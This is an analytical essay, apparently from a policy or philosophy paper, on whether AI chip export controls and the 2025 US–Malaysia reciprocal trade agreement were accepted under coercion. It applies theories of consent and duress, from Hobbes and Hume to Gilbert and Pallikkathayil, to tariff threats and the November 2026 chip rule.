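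The other argument keeps "force" narrow and relies on Russia's use of it. Article 52 does not specify who must use the force, so a state that exploits another's invasion might also procure a treaty by force. In an example from Just Security, state A threatens to attack B unless B signs an unfair agreement with C. That agreement would surely be void even though C threatened nobody. But A threatens force in order to obtain the treaty, whereas Russia did not invade Ukraine to win mineral rights for the United States. Extending the rule to Ukraine's case would endanger every bargain that a state under attack makes for help. In September 1940, while German bombers were attacking England, Britain gave the United States long leases on bases in exchange for fifty old destroyers. Few people would want a rule that discouraged allies from making such a trade.

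The destroyers were new help, however, while in Ukraine the United States suspended help it had already promised. On the expectation baseline, the destroyers proposal was therefore an offer and the Ukraine proposal a threat. The moral baseline is more contested. *Nicaragua* gives Ukraine little support, because the first measure in that case was also an end to aid. But the United States had made Ukraine a more specific promise. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, the United States, Britain and Russia committed themselves to refrain from "economic coercion designed to subordinate to their own interest" Ukraine's exercise of its sovereign rights. American officials have long regarded the memorandum as a political commitment, not a binding treaty, but it still seems to have entitled Ukraine to expect better treatment.

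Under Wertheimer's two-part test, there is a good argument that the threat was wrongful, and Ukraine's alternatives in March 2025 were plainly bad because European states could not quickly replace American intelligence. It is less clear that the threat produced the agreement. Officials tied the suspension to peace talks as well as minerals, and it had ended seven weeks before the signing. The final text was also much milder than the drafts. It created a jointly run investment fund, dropped the claim to repayment of past aid and left Ukraine as owner of its resources. The essay in the *American Journal of International Law* nevertheless describes the agreement as "signed under pressure" and as having neo-colonial features. Ukraine could have signed under pressure even though it refused twice and obtained better terms, because it would not have signed in peacetime.

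If the agreement were void, Ukraine could demand reparation for whatever the United States had gained. But it would lose the investment fund and perhaps American goodwill during a war, and it could not keep the useful parts by affirming them. Ukraine therefore has good reason not to want this protection, and Zelenskyy defended the signed version as a fair deal.

### Valid agreements that nobody freely made

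A valid treaty creates a legal obligation, and the Convention lists the only grounds on which a state may contest a treaty's validity. Economic pressure is not among them. A government may have a good claim that it signed because of unlawful intervention, or because of a tariff above the promised ceiling. It might then obtain compensation for the tariff or take countermeasures, but it would still have to perform the treaty. An agreement can therefore be valid without being voluntary in Olsaretti's sense or uncoerced in Wertheimer's, and showing that a state is bound does not show that it had an acceptable alternative.

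Many AI controls fall outside these treaty rules because governments agree to them in texts that are not treaties. The Convention covers agreements that states intend international law to govern. The Pax Silica Declaration and the EU's joint statement with Washington are political commitments, so Article 52 could not void them even if someone had threatened force. The 1969 declaration does not cover them either, because it condemns only pressure connected with the conclusion of a treaty. The rule against intervention still applies, since it concerns the pressure rather than the document. The EU's regulation also applies when a foreign government pressures the EU to sign a declaration.

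A signatory can leave a political commitment without breaking the law, which seems to compensate for the missing legal protection, but national legislation passed to carry out the commitment is harder to escape. If a government signs a non-binding text under threat of a tariff and its parliament then passes an export-control law, companies cannot contest that law in their own courts on the ground that a foreign power wanted it. Nor is there a treaty to challenge, because the foreign power never asked for one. A binding trade agreement, such as Malaysia's, at least gives later governments a text to dispute.

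## Malaysia and the United States chip controls, 2025 to 2026

Malaysia sells more to the United States than to any other country, and its data centres depend on American chips, so Washington has leverage over it through both tariffs and chip exports. The case is unusually informative because the tariff leverage largely disappeared for a while. In less than two years, the United States threatened Malaysia with tariffs, the US Supreme Court struck them down, and Washington began to rebuild them under other laws.

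### What Malaysia signed

President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The United States had announced a 24% tariff on Malaysian goods in April, Trump had threatened 25% in a July letter, and the United States had charged 19% since August. The agreement kept the 19% rate. It also removed the tariff from 1,711 product categories, which made up about 12% of Malaysia's exports to the United States, according to Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*, an analysis from the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore.

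Under Article 5.2 of the White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), Malaysia must use its own regulatory process to match every unilateral American export control that is "in force". It must also prevent its companies from backfilling or otherwise undermining those controls. This duty covers the American chip controls because they are unilateral export controls, although the article does not mention AI. Malaysia must also cooperate, within its own law, in restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign firms.

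"In force" could mean the controls that existed on the day of signing or those that exist at any later time. On the second reading, Malaysia agreed to rules that had not yet been written, including the chip rule of November 2026, which treats Malaysia itself as a place where chips are diverted. States sometimes promise to follow another body's future rules, as members of the European Union do, but EU members help make those rules.

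In return, Article 5.2.4 offers Malaysia the possibility of better treatment under US export controls. The United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation on shared security issues into account when it administers those controls, but it is not obliged to, and it alone "determines" whether Malaysia is cooperating.

Other articles let the tariffs return. Under Article 5.3.3, if Malaysia signs a new trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" and consultations fail, the United States may end the pact and bring back the April 2025 rate. Article 7.4 leaves both sides free to impose additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices, protect their security or for similar reasons. It also lets a side that thinks the other has broken the agreement take action under its own law, after consulting "when practicable". Article 7.4 applies equally to both sides, but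 a Malaysian tariff would have little effect on the American economy. Malaysia does benefit from Article 7.5, which lets either side leave on 180 days' notice.

### What refusing would have cost

The pact was unpopular at home, and on 3 November Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) defended it in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). According to MITI, if Malaysia had not signed, all its exports to the United States, its largest market, would have faced tariffs of 24% "or higher", possibly 30%, 40% or 50%. Those exports were worth RM198.65 billion in 2024. Semiconductor exports worth RM56.2 billion, which the United States was considering taxing separately on national security grounds, would also have been at risk. The ministry warned of factory closures and lost jobs.

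The ministry did not estimate the total loss, but it can be estimated roughly from its figures, assuming that semiconductors stay outside the tariff, as they did in 2025, and that the pact's exemptions cover 12% of all exports. If Malaysia signs, a 19% tariff on about RM119 billion of goods would come to RM23 billion a year. If it refuses, the higher rate would apply to about RM142 billion of goods. Malaysia's annual output is about RM1.9 trillion.

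| Tariff after refusing | Extra duty a year | Share of Malaysia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | RM12 billion | 0.6% |
| 30% | RM20 billion | 1.0% |
| 40% | RM34 billion | 1.8% |
| 50% | RM49 billion | 2.5% |

These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. At worst, exporters could cut their prices by the extra duty and keep their customers, and American buyers would probably bear part of the duty. The threat that the US Supreme Court found coercive in the Medicaid case put about one per cent of an average state's output at risk. Refusing would have cost Malaysia a smaller share of its output than that at the April rate, and a larger share at the rates the ministry feared. A tariff on semiconductors would have added to the loss, but signing did not rule one out, since Article 7.4 allows security tariffs.

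The ministry was defending a deal it had already made, so it had a reason to make refusal look damaging. It also had to argue that Malaysia had conceded nothing important. In its answer on Article 5.2, it says that the two countries will merely "cooperate" in controlling trade in sensitive goods, that any implementation remains subject to Malaysian law, and that Malaysia already has a suitable law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010. It concludes that Malaysia keeps its power to decide.

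That answer omits the article's most demanding terms, which require Malaysia to align with all unilateral American controls and to stop companies from backfilling. The phrase "through its domestic regulatory process" only governs how Malaysia carries out that duty. The ministry has a stronger argument about Article 5.1, which concerns American import restrictions on other countries. Malaysia must adopt a measure of equivalent effect or agree to a timetable, but the stated purpose is to address a "shared" concern, which leaves some room to argue that a given concern is only America's.

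The ministry's two claims are compatible. Malaysia kept the legal power to refuse, including the right to leave at six months' notice, but it might still have had no acceptable alternative to signing. Similarly, Olsaretti's Daisy is free to leave her desert city but would not survive the journey.

### Whether Malaysia could have waited

Malaysia could probably have kept negotiating without disaster, and the best evidence for this comes from its neighbours. Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines had also been negotiating with Washington for months and still had not concluded their deals by March 2026, according to *The Latest on Southeast Asia*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Yet nearly every country in the region exported more to the United States in 2025 than in 2024.

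Governments also had a particular reason to wait in October 2025. President Trump had imposed the tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that no earlier president had used for tariffs. Two lower courts had already held that the act didn't authorise them, and the Supreme Court had agreed in September to review both decisions. A government that signed in October did so a few months before it would learn whether the president had the power to carry out his threat.

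Malaysian ministers could not know how the court would rule, and the lower courts had let the tariffs stay in place while the case continued. Trump could have immediately punished a government that stalled, and he had shown with Brazil and India that he would single countries out. The semiconductor tariff rested on a different law, so the court case offered no protection against it. Even so, Malaysia could have kept negotiating at a 19% tariff, as other countries were doing, and it could fairly be expected to do so. Anwar would have had to disappoint Trump, who had come to Kuala Lumpur for the signing.

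### The tariffs fall

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The act lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, which the government argued included taxing them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that regulating does not ordinarily mean taxing, and that none of the eight other verbs in the same clause, such as "block" and "prohibit", gives any power to raise revenue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating foreign commerce (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026).

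The court ruled only on the president's power under American law, not on what the United States owes other countries or whether it may use tariffs as leverage. But the ruling meant that in October Washington had threatened something its own law did not allow. Malaysia was a little like Hilda, the bank manager who opens the safe for a robber with an empty gun, although the United States had actually collected the tariffs for months and had other means of pressure ready.

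Almost immediately after the Supreme Court overturned his earlier tariffs, Trump put a 10% tariff on imports from around the world under a 1974 trade law, which lets the president impose temporary tariffs for up to 150 days to deal with balance-of-payments problems. Malaysian goods now faced a 10% tariff whether or not Malaysia honoured the pact, which had set the rate at 19%. On 15 March the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the pact no longer applied and that Malaysia had never ratified it, according to The Star's *ART deal not applicable after US Supreme Court overturns tariffs, says Johari* (2026).

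Other accounts quote Johari as calling it "null and void", but differ on the sequence. CSIS reports that the government retreated from the statement the next day and confirmed it on 17 March. Fulcrum dates the statement to 16 March and reports that Johari partly withdrew it a day later, saying that Malaysia had heard nothing from Washington about a cancellation. Neither account mentions a formal notice to end the pact under Article 7.5.

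Malaysia may not have needed to give one. Under Article 7.2, the pact takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm in writing that they have completed their legal procedures. Malaysia had not done so, so Article 5.2 did not yet bind it. Under the ordinary law of treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified need only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. A minister's remark that his government partly retracted does not make that intention clear.

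Fulcrum considers it debatable whether the ruling affected the rest of the agreement. The articles on export controls never depended on IEEPA, and Washington could use the pact's modification clause to replace the old tariff with a new one. Fulcrum describes three possible outcomes: the original deal survives, Malaysia negotiates a lighter one, or the United States uses its new tariff investigations to demand more.

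Whether an agreement is voluntary depends partly on whether the government would have made it if it had acceptable alternatives. The events of March 2026 come closest to testing this in Malaysia's case. When the tariff stopped depending on Malaysia's signature, its trade minister, Johari, disowned the signature within a month, which suggests that Malaysia had signed because of the tariff. But Johari had not negotiated the pact. He took over in December 2025 and was already talking about renegotiating, as Anwar was by January, because many Malaysians thought the terms lopsided. Johari's remarks in March were also about tariff rates, not chips.

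In July 2025, three months before it signed the pact, Malaysia began to require permits for American AI chips leaving the country. Bloomberg had reported earlier that month that Washington was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, so the government had possible chip restrictions in mind as well as the tariffs. The permit rule was still in force in November 2026. The tariffs probably explain why Malaysia signed the pact, but they do not explain why it kept the permit rule after the tariffs fell.

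### The tariffs return

To prepare for the temporary tariff's expiry, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened two sets of investigations in March 2026 under Section 301 of the 1974 trade act, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that burden American commerce. One set covered forced labour in 60 economies, and the other covered excess manufacturing capacity in 16, including Malaysia.

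The forced-labour tariffs began on 24 July, the day the temporary tariff expired. Malaysia's rate was 10%, the lowest in a range that went up to 12.5%, and Anwar called it relatively low and promised further negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026).

On 25 November USTR (2026) announced that excess capacity in 14 economies was grounds for action. It proposed additional tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysia and was considering up to 25% if it found the consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the pact unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). The tariffs would take effect only after a public hearing on 25 January 2027. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that Washington was capping the rates at the levels in its trade deals.

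This proposal made the pact a source of pressure again. Malaysia's commitments include Article 5.2, so if its government delayed on chip controls, it could face a higher tariff on its rubber gloves. The proposal's wording is broad enough to cover Article 5.2, but no public statement shows that USTR had that article in mind, and officials may care more about Malaysia's promises to buy American goods or cut its own duties.

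Malaysia rejected the finding of excess capacity and said it would keep negotiating, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia rejects U.S. excess-capacity claims* (2026). Johari, who in March had treated the pact as dead, now relied on it. He argued that overall tariffs should not exceed the agreed 19%, and that Malaysia should keep the advantage of having signed early. The argument has some moral force, because a state that expects its partner to keep an agreement should keep it too, but it has less legal force, since Article 7.4 expressly let the United States add tariffs for unfair trade practices. Relying on the pact also made it harder for Malaysia to deny that it had any obligations under Article 5.2.

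### The chip rule of November 2026

During the tariff talks, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued its new chip rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. It also required licences for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

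The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide data-centre licence applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use, because the bureau sees no comparable military danger in them.

None of this requires Malaysia's consent. The licences bind exporters and data centres directly, and companies that ignore them risk losing American supplies. The bureau addresses governments only when it warns of import restrictions and other penalties for countries that "tolerate evasion". It says it will also consider blacklisting and temporary export bans for the people and companies involved.

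Malaysian officials responded within days. On 18 November the government said that data centres must comply with US AI chip rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). It planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington had formally communicated its requirements, and it was looking into alleged re-exports (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Six days later it was urging data centres to cut ties with seven firms that Washington had just put on the Entity List (Goh, *US AI chip blacklist*, CNA, 2026). This is more or less the conduct Article 5.2 calls for, although Malaysia had not ratified it.

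### The American case

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the bureau's new restriction on rented computing power as closing a route around existing controls. The bureau calls it a logical extension of its earlier restriction on shipments to Chinese companies. It says these companies could use the computing power to train models that help design weapons, plan cyberattacks or spread disinformation.

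Malaysia was an obvious place to look for Chinese access to restricted American chips. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not require data centres to disclose their customers. The United States had also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with a Malaysian subsidiary, over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

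On 1 December Johari admitted to parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because they had no proper records of who in the country had the chips, and said he had asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Without those records, the government could not tell whether chips had left the country. Its 2025 permit rule looked strict on paper, but an exporter who never applied for a permit had little to fear.

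The case against the rule is that it treats two different problems as one. Renting computing power to a Chinese company was lawful before November 2026, so the large Chinese share of Malaysia's capacity is evidence of a gap in American law, not of Malaysian wrongdoing. The licence requirement for the five countries is meant to stop chip smuggling, but the public evidence of smuggling out of Malaysia is weaker. Anwar said on 13 November that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia, though his government was still checking customs records and said that it had cleared nobody.

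The United States could also have asked for help first. According to Teoh, Malaysia said it had received no formal request about Megaspeed from the United States or Singapore, and the Singapore authorities complained that the Americans had given them little information or help with Singapore's own 2025 investigation. Johari's request for a list of importers supports the same point, since the United States was better placed than Malaysia to know who had bought the chips.

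The exemption for American companies is harder to judge. Washington can inspect and punish its own companies more easily than foreign ones, which is a sound security reason to check them less. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies in Malaysia an advantage over local rivals such as YTL. YTL's power company lost an eighth of its market value in the week before the rule appeared, as investors worried about its exposure to Megaspeed. The diversion argument is strong enough to justify some licensing of chips bound for Malaysia, but it is a weaker justification for threatening import restrictions, which would fall on exporters of furniture and gloves who have no part in the chip trade.

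### "No other choice"

Anwar gave his fullest reply in parliament on 1 December, as reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said Malaysia was prepared to accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies be exported only to the United States. He had told Trump, the US secretary of state and the US trade representative so at a meeting in Manila. He did not expect the condition to be a problem, because "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to develop its semiconductor and electronics industries.

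He also said that Malaysia would accept nothing beyond that condition and would not agree to stop companies from China or anywhere else from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. A week earlier, he had said that the American curbs would not change Malaysia's ties with China and that Malaysia was not leaning towards either side, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026).

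The condition Anwar described concerned chips coming out of Malaysian factories, while the bureau's rule restricts chips going into Malaysia and computing power that data centres sell to Chinese companies.

| | The bureau's rule | Anwar's account |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Advanced chips sent to Malaysia, and large-scale computing power for Chinese companies | Chips that American companies make in Malaysia |
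| How | Exporters and data centres need a licence | The chips may be exported only to the United States |
| American companies | Exempt from the Malaysian licence requirement if they report | The only companies covered |

The bureau's summary of the rule contains no requirement to export only to the United States. The closest provision tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging plants must make before exporting advanced chips, and Malaysia packages a good share of the world's chips. Anwar may have been describing a separate demand from the trade talks, since he mentioned existing agreements and said that this was where negotiations stood, or he may have misunderstood or simplified the rule. In either case, his acceptance does not show that Malaysia endorsed the chip rule. His ministries' actions on data centres and blacklisted firms are better evidence of whether it did.

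Anwar refused to stop Chinese companies from building chip factories in Malaysia, but the rule does not require this. Article 5.2 of the pact could require it, if a Malaysian factory making chips for China counted as undermining American controls. He may have been objecting to the pact without saying so.

Anwar's "no other choice" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because he tied it to the goal of a bigger electronics industry, and a government with that goal has to accept the terms of the companies that can build one. He compared the condition to a Saudi investor in Malaysia's oil sector insisting that the oil be sent to Saudi Arabia for processing. Most people would call that a commercial offer, which Malaysia could refuse and be no poorer than before. The comparison fails in one respect, since by Anwar's account the American government set the condition, not the companies.

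Existing data centres are in a different position from future factories. Data-centre projects accounted for RM95.8 billion of approved investment in the first half of 2026, nearly 44% of the national total, compared with 0.4% in 2021. By mid-November, before the rule appeared, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new projects had stalled. On 6 December Anwar said that tens of thousands of workers could be affected and told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the impact, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). For those workers, "no other choice" may be close to literally true.

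### The tests, stage by stage

The table applies the four tests to each stage. The expectation baseline is the position in January 2025 for tariffs and before the November rule for chips. Zimmerman's condition is met if the proposer was keeping the recipient from something better.

| Stage | Expectation baseline | Moral baseline | Reasonable alternative? | Zimmerman's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
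| October 2025: sign, or face 24% or more | Threat | Threat | Probably, by continuing to negotiate | Met |
| March 2026: 10% for everyone, signed or not | No proposal | No proposal | Yes; the minister disowned the pact | Does not arise |
| November 2026: satisfy Washington, or face up to 25% | Threat | Threat | Yes, at least until early 2027 | Met |
| November 2026: buyers must get licences for chips | A loss for buyers, but no demand on the government | No wrong, if the security exception holds | Few for existing data centres | Met, unless the proposer's motive matters |
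| November 2026: stop evasion, or face penalties | Threat | Threat for import restrictions; probably not for new licence rules | Poor, but compliance asks for little | Met, unless the proposer's motive matters |

The result in the first row depends on the date used for comparison. Compared with the day before the signing, when Malaysian goods faced a 19% tariff, the October proposal was part offer and part threat, because signing brought exemptions and refusing risked a higher rate. But using that date treats the tariff that the United States itself imposed in August as part of Malaysia's normal position. On the moral baseline, the proposal was a threat whichever date is used, because the tariffs exceeded the limits the United States had promised at the WTO.

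In the third row, the moral baseline leads to the same result under a different American law. Section 301 clearly authorises tariffs, so the Supreme Court's objection to the IEEPA tariffs doesn't apply, but a US statute cannot cancel a promise to Malaysia. If Malaysia has excess capacity that harms American producers, WTO rules allow remedies for particular subsidised or dumped goods, but they do not allow a member to decide the matter alone and tax nearly everything another member sells to it.

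The tariffs meet Zimmerman's condition most easily. Malaysia would have preferred to trade on the terms of January 2025, which were clearly feasible, and Washington prevented it. The chip rule also meets the letter of the condition, since Malaysian companies had been buying chips without licences until the rule stopped them. If the proposer must also have created the obstacle in order to profit from it, the result for chips depends on whether the rule was really meant to stop diversion. The evidence about Malaysia's missing records makes that plausible, and nothing public suggests that officials wrote the rule to extract concessions from Kuala Lumpur. Washington could still come to use it that way, by approving licences faster when trade talks go well.

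Neither the October pact nor the November chip measures clearly count as coercion under Wertheimer's two-part test. In October 2025 Washington made a wrongful threat, but waiting was a fair alternative for Malaysia. In November 2026 Malaysia's data centres had few alternatives to American chips, but Washington was probably entitled to put conditions on selling them. Anwar's phrase fits the November situation better, although Malaysia signed an agreement only in October.

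If the bureau decided, under the last row, that Malaysia was tolerating evasion and responded with restrictions on its exports, it would be threatening something the United States had promised not to do. Malaysia's largest market and its chip supply would both depend on its answer, so it would have a much stronger claim that whatever it agreed to next was coerced. Malaysia could reduce the risk of a penalty by asking its neighbours to refuse with it. Anwar had begun to do this by 6 December, when he said he had raised the rule with Singapore's prime minister, hoped to discuss it with Indonesia's president, and wanted a common position among the members of ASEAN. Three of the other four countries on the bureau's list are ASEAN members.

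## What agreement given under pressure is worth

People who object to AI controls adopted under pressure usually want to show that the state does not have to keep them. Their argument runs:

1. A state's agreement gives a rule authority over that state only if the agreement is voluntary.
2. Agreement won by a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative is not voluntary.
3. So agreement won in that way gives the rule no authority over the state.

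A rule has authority in this sense if the state's agreement gives it a reason to follow the rule, even when its ministers would now prefer a different one. This is separate from legal validity, which a treaty signed under economic pressure normally has. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the controls has to reject a premise or find another source for their authority.

### Promises made out of fear

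Hobbes thought that an agreement made out of fear is still voluntary, just as a man who throws his cargo overboard to stop his ship from sinking does so willingly. In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that promises made out of fear are therefore binding. A prisoner of war who promises a ransom in exchange for his life must pay it after his release, because he has received what he bargained for and no law forbids the payment. Likewise, a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear of a stronger one must keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises.

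One argument for Hobbes's rule is practical. If prisoners' promises were not binding, captors would have less reason to let prisoners live. Similarly, a large state would have less reason to lower a tariff in return for a small state's promise if promises made in fear were never binding. States have since abandoned the rule for treaties obtained by armed force, but they have kept something close to it for treaties obtained by tariffs.

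In Hobbes's example, the captor has already done his part by sparing the prisoner. But where neither side has yet performed and no power stands above them both, Hobbes held that a reasonable suspicion of bad faith cancels the agreement. A government that promised chip controls in return for a lower tariff could invoke that suspicion if it then saw its partner preparing new tariffs under another law. So even the theory most favorable to agreements made under pressure doesn't hold the weaker side to its promise if the stronger side seems unlikely to keep its own.

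In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume argued against the idea that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He wrote that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not freely consent to the captain's rule by staying on board when he would drown if he jumped off.

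Hume's sleeper, who was carried aboard a ship, never agreed to anything, so the example mainly counts against treating silence as agreement. It applies less to a state that has signed a declaration. A country that built its data centres around American chips does not accept new conditions from Washington just by continuing to buy the chips. Unlike the sleeper, though, its government consciously chose the supplier.

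The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues more directly that a forced agreement is still an agreement. Many philosophers disagree, because they hold that agreements create obligations and that agreeing under coercion does not. In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, Gilbert (1993) replies that on this view nobody could know whether they had agreed to something without first making a delicate moral judgement about the pressure on them. Ministers would have to settle whether a tariff threat was wrongful before they could tell whether they had agreed to a deal. Ordinary speech also allows for forced agreement. If someone asks "Why did you agree to that?" and hears "He forced me to", both speakers assume that the agreement took place.

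For Gilbert, an agreement is a joint decision. Each party openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other, and from then on neither can cancel alone. The obligation comes from this joint commitment, whatever the reasons for entering it. In her example, Ben agrees to marry Emily while her father points a shotgun at him. Ben now has an obligation, but the father may have no moral right to the wedding and no grounds for complaint if Ben backs out. If keeping a forced agreement would do great harm, the person who made it should break it. Someone who agrees at knifepoint to sit still while an intruder ransacks the house may even have a duty to escape.

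The obligation that survives pressure is thin. Gilbert finds it even in a whimsical agreement between two friends that one will say "Bip" and the other "Bop". If a state's forced promise binds it no more than that, and the state that forced the promise cannot demand performance, critics of the controls concede very little by accepting that the obligation exists. Gilbert's account is more useful for explaining why a powerful state would want a signature it had to force. People who think they have agreed feel some obligation to comply, and a later cabinet that never faced the pressure may keep the controls because its predecessor promised to.

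Chwang is more sceptical and argues that coercing a promise is a much less reliable way to get something done than coercing the act itself or getting a promise that is freely given. The chip controls of 2025 and 2026 support this. Malaysia's pledge to align with American export controls depended on a ratification that never came, while Washington's licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia took effect without any foreign signature.

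### Why a threat can cancel consent

The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil disagrees with Gilbert about forced promises. In an interview with Marshall, *rethinking the formula of humanity*, she started from a mugger who demands money or a life. The mugger takes away an option the victim is entitled to, that of keeping both, so handing over the wallet does not transfer ownership of the money as it usually would. Pallikkathayil says the victim has lost "normative authority", the power to change by choice what others may do and what one owes them. She thinks a forced promise fails to bind for the same reason.

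On this account, the victim's mind is working normally, and the victim still acts and remains answerable for the choice. If a terrorist threatens to kill someone's family unless that person helps plant bombs, we may judge the person less harshly for helping, but we still judge them.

The two philosophers agree that the person who made the threat cannot demand that the promise be kept. They disagree about whether the promise still creates any obligation. If it does, a government that drops AI controls once the pressure ends is breaking a weak commitment for good reasons, and if it doesn't, the government has no commitment to break.

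Pallikkathayil's account also suggests that the argument's first premise is badly worded. *Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty 2019) describes two cases in which a customer wants to enter the VIP area of a nightclub in financial trouble. In the first he threatens to stop coming, and in the second he threatens to spread false rumours. Either would cost the owner $1,000. The owner gives in equally voluntarily in both cases, but the consent is valid only in the first, because the customer has every right to stay at home but no right to spread lies.

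Pressure can therefore invalidate consent in one case but not the other, even when the consent is equally voluntary in both. The first premise should use Wertheimer's two-part test instead of voluntariness. A tariff above a promised ceiling resembles the rumours, while a refusal to sell chips that nobody was entitled to buy resembles the boycott, however much the buyer needs them. With this change, the argument seems sound, but it covers far fewer agreements than critics of American pressure would like.

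It also covers some agreements that followed no spoken threat. In another of Dougherty's cases, a man has a reputation for smashing the glasses of anyone who refuses to be pinched, and a frightened stranger lets him do it. The man has said nothing and may not intend to smash anything, but the stranger's consent is still invalid. An ally that signs only because its protector is known to punish refusals could likewise argue that its consent is invalid, if the reputation is accurate and the punishment would be wrongful.

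Agreements usually involve states other than the one applying the pressure. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) note that everyone thinks a coercer cannot rely on the consent it extracts, but that the party receiving consent is not always the coercer. Dougherty imagines a bully who will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. She asks the bystander to smash the teapot, and the bystander doesn't wrong her by doing so. Similarly, if Malaysia asked Singapore for customs records on chips in order to avoid an American penalty, Singapore could act on the request without wronging Malaysia, even if the United States could not cite the request as proof of free agreement.

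Pallikkathayil's account is hardest to apply where nobody has settled what a state is entitled to. She remarks that people's rights stay indeterminate without just political institutions. For example, no obvious rule fixes how loudly someone may play music next door, and neither neighbour is entitled to decide alone. With chips, unlike tariffs, the supplier usually decides alone what the buyer is entitled to.

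### Three uses of one question

Mitchell Berman, the critic of the Medicaid judgment, argues that the answer to "was it coerced?" can depend on whether someone wants to condemn the proposer, excuse the recipient or cancel a promise. According to Garnett, Berman thinks the question about promises is ultimately a version of the question about excuses. Ferzan's *Consent and Coercion* similarly separates the coercer's blameworthiness from the involuntariness of the victim's choice, and suggests that people who seem to disagree about a case may be answering different questions.

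The three can easily diverge in dealings over AI controls. A government might yield to pressure and ban a Chinese supplier, breaking its contract with that supplier.

| Pressure on the government | Was the pressure wrong? | Does its promise to adopt the ban bind it? | Is it excused for breaking the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlawful tariff, when it could have kept negotiating | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
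| An unlawful tariff that would close its main industry | Yes | Not towards the state that threatened it | Largely |
| The loss of chips it was never owed, which would close its data centres | Probably not | Yes | Partly |

Someone who harms a third person under threat may still owe them compensation. Dougherty describes someone who kicks a bystander because a gunman will shoot them otherwise. The kick is justified, but the kicker still owes an apology and, if possible, compensation, because nobody may shift the burden of escaping a threat onto a third person. Similarly, a government that tells a Chinese company it had no choice may be telling the truth and still owe the company money.

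### Rules that a state may not refuse

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a state was entitled to refuse. The strongest defence of pressure is that it had no such entitlement. Holding an attacker's arm does not wrong him, and a state that endangers others may have no better claim to be left alone. If so, a penalty for refusing would, on the moral baseline, take away nothing the state had a right to.

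The philosopher Thomas Christiano worked this out for greenhouse gases in *Climate change and state consent* (2015) and restated the general theory in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016). There he holds that states share a few morally mandatory aims that they can achieve only together. These are peace and security, protection from the worst human rights abuses, avoiding environmental disaster, relieving severe poverty, and a decent system of trade and finance. Almost all states have accepted them in major treaties. By contrast, he considers the aims of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, desirable but does not feel obliged to support them.

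A state may still refuse a particular scheme for pursuing a mandatory aim. People disagree reasonably about what works, and different approaches let the world experiment. But the state must refuse in good faith and propose a feasible alternative. It loses its immunity if its reasons are irrational, for example if it denies what 97% of well-informed scientists accept about the climate. It also loses it if it wants to free-ride on others' efforts, or if its refusal would defeat the aim, as when one group adopts its own rules of the road. Other states may then press it to join, and perhaps coerce it, as far as is proportionate and prudent.

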